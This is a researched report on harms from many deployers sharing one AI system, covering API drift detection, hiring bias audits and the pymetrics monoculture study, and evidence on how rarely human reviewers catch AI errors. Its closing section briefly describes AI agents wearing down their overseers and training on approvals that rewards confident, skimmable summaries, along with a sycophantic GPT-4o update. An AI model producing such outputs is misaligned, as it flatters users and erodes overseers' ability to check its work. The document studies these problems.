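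Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by searching for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, even a tiny change to the model can switch which token it outputs. They found such prompts for most of the services they tested, and their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the model's replies.

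Both methods can show that something has changed but not whether the change is harmful. They could also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly check would have reached a faulty server only about once every five days.

A shared model makes drift monitoring easier in one respect. If 30 lenders rent the same model through the same platform, one lender's checks can serve them all. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers share the work through community-run observatories.

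### False alarms

A monitor that is sensitive enough to catch small changes may also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five detectors on 30 simulated daily batches of census data with no drift, and repeated the test with different batch sizes. The PSI, with an alarm level of 0.2, gave these results:

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
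|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

Chance explains much of this. With k bins and n new records, the index averages roughly (k − 1)/n even when the population is unchanged. Singh used ten bins, so 50 records give an average of 0.18, just below the alarm level. The invented lender would rarely get a false alarm because it has 400 applicants a day. A small lender that checked every day would get them often.

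The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better. It averaged fewer than one false alarm a month and detected up to 90% of the days with drift when the shift was large. Another detector also raised few false alarms, but it missed almost all the drift.

Very large samples cause a different problem, because even trivial changes become statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

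Acting on a false alarm can make a model worse. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that adapt when a detector signals drift. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 combinations of model and detector, and with fewer errors in only two.

Simple counts can be enough to detect some local faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 of its own imaging algorithms. Staff noticed that two had fallen to zero weekly runs, and traced one failure to a changed label on the scans. The misreading of weekly wages would not change such counts.

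### When every deployer gets the alarm

Solozobov lists several responses to a serious alarm, including more manual review, a more conservative policy and a return to an earlier model. Each is reasonable for a single lender, but if 30 lenders get the alarm in the same week and respond the same way, their response is itself a shock to the market.

Suppose the faulty update makes each of the 30 lenders wrongly refuse 20 of its 400 daily applicants, or 600 people a day in total. If every lender responds with a stricter cut-off that refuses another 40, the cut-off shuts out 1,200 people a day, twice as many as the fault did. Manual review could run short of staff. If loan officers normally read 80 of each lender's 400 files, reading them all would take five times as many officers, and all 30 lenders would be trying to hire them at once. If the lenders all switched to the same rival model, they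 would share its faults instead.

These figures are illustrative, and none of the studies above tested what happens when many deployers respond together. The danger also depends on which fallback the lenders use. Returning to the previous version of the model is probably safest, because they already know how it behaves, but the provider must still offer it. The lenders could also reduce the shock by choosing different fallbacks or switching gradually.

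Simultaneous alarms would also be strong evidence of a shared fault if someone collected them. Suppose each lender has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week. In a typical week, one or two of the 30 lenders would have a false alarm, so a lender that knows only about its own alarm can't conclude much from it. If false alarms are independent, ten or more lenders would have one in the same week only about once in 860,000 weeks.

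Christmas or a recession might set off many alarms at once. Comparing lenders that use the updated model with lenders that don't would help to separate the effects of such events from those of the update, because a recession would affect both groups. Pooled data could also reveal shifts too small to trigger an alarm. A rise in the index to 0.06 at one lender might be due to an advertising campaign, but 30 lenders are unlikely to have started similar campaigns in the same week.

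Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried a shared monitoring system at two UK hospital trusts, using past chest X-rays and two commercial AI tools. The X-rays stayed at each trust, and only summary results went to a central dashboard. The researchers set each monitor of the tools' findings to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and saw few signs of drift. But they could report on the tools' inputs and outputs at only one trust, because the system kept raw data for 30 days and they extracted the other trust's data too late. Neither supplier updated its tool during the study, so the study did not test whether the system could detect a faulty update at both trusts.

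## Can a bias audit detect harm that arises across many employers?

A bias audit can find a fault present from the start because it compares groups of people rather than periods of time. Most of the evidence on these audits comes from hiring, where many employers rent screening software from the same few vendors.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual audit starts with selection rates, the share of each group that a system approves or sends to the next stage. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer's software advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7.

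US guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is called the four-fifths rule, and it is not a legal definition of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

Chance can produce a low ratio when there are few applicants, so auditors often add a test of statistical significance:

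z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. The example above gives a z of 2.1, so the employer fails both tests. If the software had advanced 39 women, the ratio would still have been below 0.8, but z would have been only 1.6. With those rates and ten times as many applicants, z would have been about 5. A small employer can therefore pass the significance test with a disparity that would make a large one fail.

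An audit also covers only the groups somebody chose to compare. Auditors compare sexes and ethnic groups, not weekly-paid and monthly-paid workers. An audit of the lenders with the faulty update would detect the fault only if it affected one sex or ethnic group much more than another.

### Four employers that all pass

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same four employers, and each employer rejects 40% of every group. Every impact ratio is 1, so all four employers pass their audits.

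In this example, 1,000 people apply to the same four employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. If the employers decide independently, about 26 people (0.4⁴, or 2.6%) are rejected by all four. If the employers share one algorithm, all four reject the same 400 people. Each employer's bias audit gives the same result in both cases.

An auditor can tell the two cases apart only by tracking each person's results across all four employers. Merging the employers' records into one audit would not distinguish the cases, because in both the merged records would contain 4,000 applications and 2,400 acceptances, spread equally across the groups.

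Small disparities can grow across employers. Suppose each of four employers advances 50% of one group and 40% of another, a ratio of 0.8, which just passes the audit. If they decide independently, about 6% of the first group and 13% of the second are rejected by all four, so the second group's rate is about twice the first's. If they share an algorithm and so reject the same people, those rates rise to 50% and 60%.

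### Four million applications to one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) followed people in this way, using records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applications. It supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

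Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommends every applicant who scores at least 0.5 out of 1. The average position received 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read, so Bommasani and colleagues count every applicant the model does not recommend as rejected.

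With all the positions pooled, every group passed the four-fifths rule, as in earlier research by pymetrics. But US guidelines apply the rule to one job at a time, and the results by position were much worse.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
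| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants. When several hundred positions are tested, some will fail a significance test by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Without it, the figure was 17.6%. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

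Pooling hid this because disparities in different positions can cancel out. Suppose one employer advances 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. A second advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants. Together they advance 110 of 200 white applicants and 100 of 200 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91, which is much closer to parity. Pooling can also show a disparity that neither employer has. If one employer accepts nearly everyone, another accepts hardly anyone, and white applicants mostly apply to the first while Black applicants mostly apply to the second, the pooled ratio will be low even if both employers treat the groups equally.

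The games contained no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. An outside team funded by pymetrics had inspected seven of the models and confirmed that their training limited adverse impact. Evidently, a check at that stage does not guarantee equal results among real applicants.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which weakens these figures. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total harm because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people reported their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to answer.

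### Shut out of every position

Most people in the data applied to only one position, but about 534,000 applied to several. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 21 people.

Some people would be rejected everywhere even if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline for how often this would happen. For someone who applied to three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants, the baseline chance of being rejected from all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%. They averaged this chance over everyone who made the same number of applications.

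The actual rate of systemic rejection was above the baseline for every number of applications. Pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Four independent decisions at that rate would reject about 3% of people all four times, compared with the actual 10%. The true baseline differs somewhat from 3% because it depends on which positions people chose.

Some applicants were rejected by more than one employer because the employers used the same model. At least 42 models served more than one company, and an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would get the same score at another. But few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect every application a person made through pymetrics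 during that time.

### Would separate employers have rejected the same people?

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether this pattern is normal in hiring by reanalysing an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between 2019 and 2021, the three economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which applications got a reply. The companies used a mixture of human and automated screening.

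Here the baseline fit the data well, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard nothing from either, compared with a baseline of 57.7%. For applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard nothing from any, compared with a baseline of 33.3%, and for those with ten, 3.2% did, compared with 6.4%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess rejection in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by one central vendor.

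This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, as an experiment on discrimination requires. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and employers that never share an algorithm will still tend to reject the same weak ones. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, with a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, and half are weak, with a 60% chance. Each employer still rejects 40% overall. But four separate employers would now shut out

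0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.6⁴ = 6.6%

of applicants, compared with a baseline of 2.6%, although they share nothing. Bommasani and colleagues also had to decide which résumés belonged to the same "person", and counted two as one applicant if they had the same name and several other details but different addresses.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how good the real applicants were, which affects their finding on systemic rejection but not the one on adverse impact. The data therefore show that pymetrics' models rejected the same people more often than expected by chance, but they don't show how much of the excess came from employers sharing a vendor. A better comparison would follow real applicants through employers that screen separately.

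### Would it help to apply more widely?

The people who were rejected from every position they applied for may have applied for the wrong jobs. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because a model always produces the same output from the same game results. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and got usable results for 939 of them. At least 52 models recommended each of these applicants.

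Applicants are unlikely to apply for 495 jobs, so they then ran a more realistic test. They limited each person to models that had judged someone who applied for at least one of the same jobs, assuming that such people want similar jobs. This left an average of 145 models per applicant. When they drew models at random from each person's list, it took 25 before fewer than one applicant in 1,000 got no recommendation, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

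One in 1,000 is less than one person in a sample of 939, so the number depends heavily on the few applicants the models scored worst. It may also understate the effort, because several positions can use the same model. A recommendation only gets an applicant to a recruiter, who may still reject them.

The data also do not show whom the employers hired, or what happened when people applied to companies that did not use pymetrics. Screening by game may differ from screening by résumé. The records end in 2022, so they provide little evidence about the language models employers can now use to read résumés. However, Kim and colleagues found substantial systemic rejection when they simulated a hiring market with such models.

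### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish the selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex, and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

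In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to applicants. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two companies with the same model can have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

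The audits that employers publish may also be the more favorable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the students found were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. *Null Compliance* gives a possible reason: a bad result could help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not publishing is comparatively small.

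Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116 by November 2024. In their larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough for it to count towards the 53%.

Missing data made even the good results uncertain. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them all. In that extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share was 28%.

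For software that gives applicants a score, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often set a much higher cutoff. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it will interview about 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, and the ratio drops to about 0.7.

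Enforcement has also been poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI has an interest in the matter because it conducted the audits behind a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

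### One analysis, several audits

Local Law 144 lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different jobs. Pooling gives small employers a large enough sample, but it can also hide disparities, as happened at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example appears to merge all the data across positions and even employers.

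An employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that it was often impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found audits from different companies with many identical numbers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that probably drew on the same underlying analyses. Somebody who read all four might think each company had tested the software and found similar results, when there may have been only one test.

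The law permits auditors to combine employers' data, but only as totals for each group, which cannot show systemic rejection, where every employer rejected the same people. A vendor with one account for each applicant can check for this, as the pymetrics study demonstrated, but the law places its duties on employers and does not require anyone to run the check.

### Is monoculture harmful?

Researchers disagree about whether a shared algorithm is bad for the job market. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can be bad for employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises their model, in which two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own method or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, but the two firms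 together hire weaker people than if both had used their own methods. This happens because two separate judgments contain more information than one judgment used twice.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) are more concerned about applicants whom a shared algorithm shuts out of work altogether. They consider this a problem even when those applicants belong to no protected group. In later work, Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, argues that those people could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would spread the chances more widely. For example, each employer could add some randomness to its screening.

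The main reply is that employers usually have a fixed number of jobs. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and applicants, and finds that the same number of people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the four employers in the earlier example have 125 vacancies each, 500 of the 1,000 applicants will get jobs and 500 will not. Under independent screening, more people pass at least one employer's test, but they compete for the same 500 jobs.

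Sharing one algorithm changes who gets the jobs. In Peng and Garg's model, each algorithm's score is the applicant's true value plus a random error. When many firms make independent errors, strong applicants nearly always get a high score from at least one firm, so the firms together hire almost exactly the best people, provided very large errors are rare. With one shared algorithm, a single error can shut a strong applicant out of every firm, and a weaker applicant gets the job.

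In Peng and Garg's model, as in Kim and colleagues' simulation, a shared algorithm helps successful applicants get jobs they prefer and reduces the advantage of sending out many applications. Everyone who finds a job in Peng and Garg's model gets their first choice.

Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 paper) defend monoculture further. In their example, three candidates compete for two jobs at different firms. If both firms use the same random ranking, each candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own random ranking, each candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 combinations, so the chance is one in three either way. They apply the same reasoning to social groups. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, sharing one is more dangerous than using a mixture. If none is, a group whose members sit in the middle of every list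 could still lose out under a mixture, but would be safe under a single algorithm.

They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all outcomes come from one ranking. With many algorithms, the results depend on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the argument about information. In their simulations, separate algorithms usually beat a single algorithm of the same quality and were better at finding good candidates whom early evidence had underrated. A shared algorithm that combined all the separate ones hired the best people of all, but they admit this may not be practical. They also note that real employers' errors are correlated, so using separate algorithms will help less than the simulations suggest.

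### What the fixed number of jobs does not settle

The reply refutes the claim that a shared algorithm must leave more people unemployed. The 400 people in the earlier example do not amount to 374 more people without work. But the reply does not refute several other objections to shared screening.

Peng and Garg find that a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude people whom firms would have hired if they had known the truth about them. They also say their results do not address racial or other biases that spread through monoculture. Adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions would be just as serious even if every vacancy were filled.

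The assumption also fits some markets better than others. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to credit because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. But the invented lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of default is below 4%. When the faulty update makes 30 such lenders refuse weekly-paid workers, nobody else gets those loans unless the lenders raise that limit.

The argument that inspection can detect harm across employers depends on who has access to the data. The pymetrics data partly support this argument because a single set of records let researchers examine 156 employers at once. But those employers used hundreds of different pymetrics models rather than a single algorithm, and the company's own pooled analysis had found nothing to worry about. New York's auditors have often struggled to get the data they need.

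Hedden and Raghavan mostly consider a market where algorithms make the whole hiring decision. At pymetrics' clients, the software mainly decided whose application a person would read, and the number of people who reach that stage is not fixed. In the example, 974 of the 1,000 applicants get past at least one employer's software when employers screen independently, but only 600 do when they share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan answer that reaching a recruiter is worth little to somebody who does not get the job, though it may bring some confidence or interview practice. That overlooks the recruiter's chance to notice that the software was wrong. If the shared algorithm misjudged some of the other 400, no recruiter at the four employers will see their applications.

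## How often do human reviewers catch a wrong output, and can they see a shared fault?

A recruiter or loan officer who reads a file may notice that the software got it wrong. Many organisations rely on this kind of check, and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules will require some form of it. But a reviewer can miss an error, or correct it without looking for its cause.

### Three ways to involve a person

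Human oversight can refer to quite different jobs:

- Approving each output, as when a doctor reads an AI-drafted reply before sending it to a patient.
- Watching and stepping in, as when an employee lets software pay invoices but can halt it.
- Reviewing totals, as when a manager looks at last month's refusals and decides whether to keep using the system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines real-time oversight as halting, changing or overriding single outputs. Systemic oversight often uses data from days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. The paper adds a compliance layer, in which people enforce laws and contracts.

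A reviewer who approves each output can stop an error before it does harm, but sees only one case at a time. Reviewing totals can reveal a pattern, but only after the system has made many decisions. Watching the system as it runs falls between the two, and it works only if the person understands what the system is doing well enough to take over in time.

A person doing any of the three jobs needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which a tired reviewer may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly, according to earlier research cited in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). A loan officer may have the power to overrule the software but know nothing about the update that caused the error.

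### Hits, misses and false alarms

Checking outputs is a detection task. A hit is a wrong output that the reviewer flags, a miss is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 192 people answered hard two-option questions about law, medicine and an invented language with help from an AI model. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. Each person got four questions, and the model had answered exactly three of them correctly beforehand.

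The model was therefore wrong on 192 questions, and people answered 72 of those (38%) correctly. But they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly. They scored 71% overall, and would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave.

The 72 successes also overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked it again. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in several ways. These methods may fail with a newer model whose mistakes are consistent.

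The participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Professionals reviewing work in their own field might do much better.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues tested this with 20 primary care doctors in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a mistyped drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two overlooked signs of an emergency. One missed a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

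In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the drafts, and only one corrected all four. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught similar shares of false statements and omissions, about a quarter to a third of each.

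Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit does not prove that a doctor reviewed the draft carefully.

After the test, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. A survey of staff is therefore a poor substitute for a test with known errors.

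The study was small, and the patients were fictitious. Doctors who know a patient may notice things that these doctors could not, but on a busy day they may read less carefully.

### Experts and teaching videos

A second experiment measured false alarms as well as hits. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated each video on their own, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own ratings.

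Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that were at least two points off on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could make mistakes but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism.

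Experts who noticed an error usually did not change their rating. The experts revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. They had already given their own ratings, and keeping them was often the right response to a wrong suggestion. Failing to act on doubts would be a serious problem in a workplace where the AI's output takes effect unless somebody objects, because the error would then go through.

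The 44% figure probably overstates the experts' ability to catch errors. Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so a careful viewer could find every one that remained. One real mistake in the videos was harder to catch. A narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts rated the explanation as essentially correct when working without the AI. One expert commented that they did not know enough to judge.

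### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can make a person do the wrong thing because the software recommends it, or fail to act because the software raised no alert.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

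Most of the radiologists could judge these images and would probably have answered correctly without the wrong suggestion. Expertise helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free advice, and the other got advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower.

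The newsletter *AI-Rx*, by Patel, reports averages of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with sound advice, with errors in three of the six cases. It gives the difference as 14 points, presumably after a statistical adjustment, since the two averages are 11.6 points apart. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered the doctors' scores by about 23 points on the other three. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

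People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In one simulated study it cites, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without advice.

Looking for more evidence does not necessarily correct the bias. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people answers from GPT-4 and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that supports what they already believe.

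### Rare errors, little time and fading skill

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in most working systems.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | How often people caught the error or gave the right answer anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, doctors | 22% | about 33% |
| Dong and colleagues, teaching experts | 28% | 44% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | 30% | 20% to 46% |
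| Recchia and colleagues, non-experts | 25% | 38% |

The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the experiments, but in all of them people got fewer than half of the cases right when the output was wrong. Someone reviewing a system that errs 1% of the time will see about 99 sound outputs for every bad one. Biro and colleagues suggest that even in their test, the many good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If that is right, catch rates in ordinary work could be lower than those in the table.

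Reviewers may also have very little time. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those who looked for the AI's weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades felt better about the work, though Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the experts caught.

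Software can add to the workload by producing text nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 staff at a New York health system used AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. Mistakes in such drafts can also take up doctors' time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on a study of 146,000 conversations.

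The last difficulty is that reviewers can gradually lose the skills they need to check a machine's work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails. A loan officer who has read the software's summaries for five years may no longer be good at reading bank statements.

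### Can mandatory oversight make things worse?

If reviewers miss most errors, requiring human review may create undeserved confidence in the system. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after surveying 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world.

Green found three policy approaches to human oversight. Some policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve the results without scrutiny. Others let officials overrule the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, usually by people who can disagree with the system, understand it and consider other information.

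According to Green, the evidence gives little reason to expect any of these to work reliably. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as by detaining people the algorithm recommended for release. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

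In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was concerned about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. It still allowed courts to use the program in sentencing, partly because judges could overrule it. Green argues that such safeguards make a doubtful system acceptable without fixing it, and that they shift the blame for its errors from the leaders who bought it to front-line staff with little power over it.

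Green's evidence that oversight is unreliable is stronger than the evidence that it is worthless. One study Green cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's errors. Even a reviewer who catches a third of the dangerous messages to patients prevents some harm, provided the hospital would have used the software anyway. The argument that oversight legitimizes a system is strongest where the system is approved because a human reviewer is promised.

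Green's proposal, which does not remove the reviewers, would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could use the system. The evidence requirement would at least force agencies to measure catch rates. Publishing the justifications might also help with shared faults, because anyone could see which agencies depended on the same product.

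### AI agents and their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent may repeatedly ask its user for permission to continue, and users who get many such requests stop paying close attention to them. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them.

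Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the user practises the underlying skill less and loses track of what the agent is doing, so each approval becomes less informed. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, a tired user's quick approval may teach the system to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are even harder to review properly.

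That loop could spread a local weakness, because a provider that trains one model on approvals from thousands of deployers would pass the resulting habits on to all of them, including those with careful reviewers. OpenAI believes that users' ratings had a similar effect on its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives its user a document to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a long plan. They agree that better tools and clearer records would help, but say these would not relieve a reviewer who has been approving requests for six hours.

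Their position paper contains no measurements of its own. The evidence it cites for lasting damage is less direct than its slogan suggests, since some of it is self-reported and one study is about people writing essays with AI. The claim that reviewers become careless when asked to approve too much is more plausible than the claim that AI agents are permanently weakening their judgment.

### Do better designs help?

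Part of the trouble is that people who see an answer before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision first. At the hypothetical lender, the officer would estimate the applicant's income from the bank statements before seeing the software's figure.

The experts who rated teaching videos gave their own ratings first and kept 79% of them after seeing a planted error, whereas wrong suggestions changed most of the radiologists' answers. The two tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also reports that making people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that do this.

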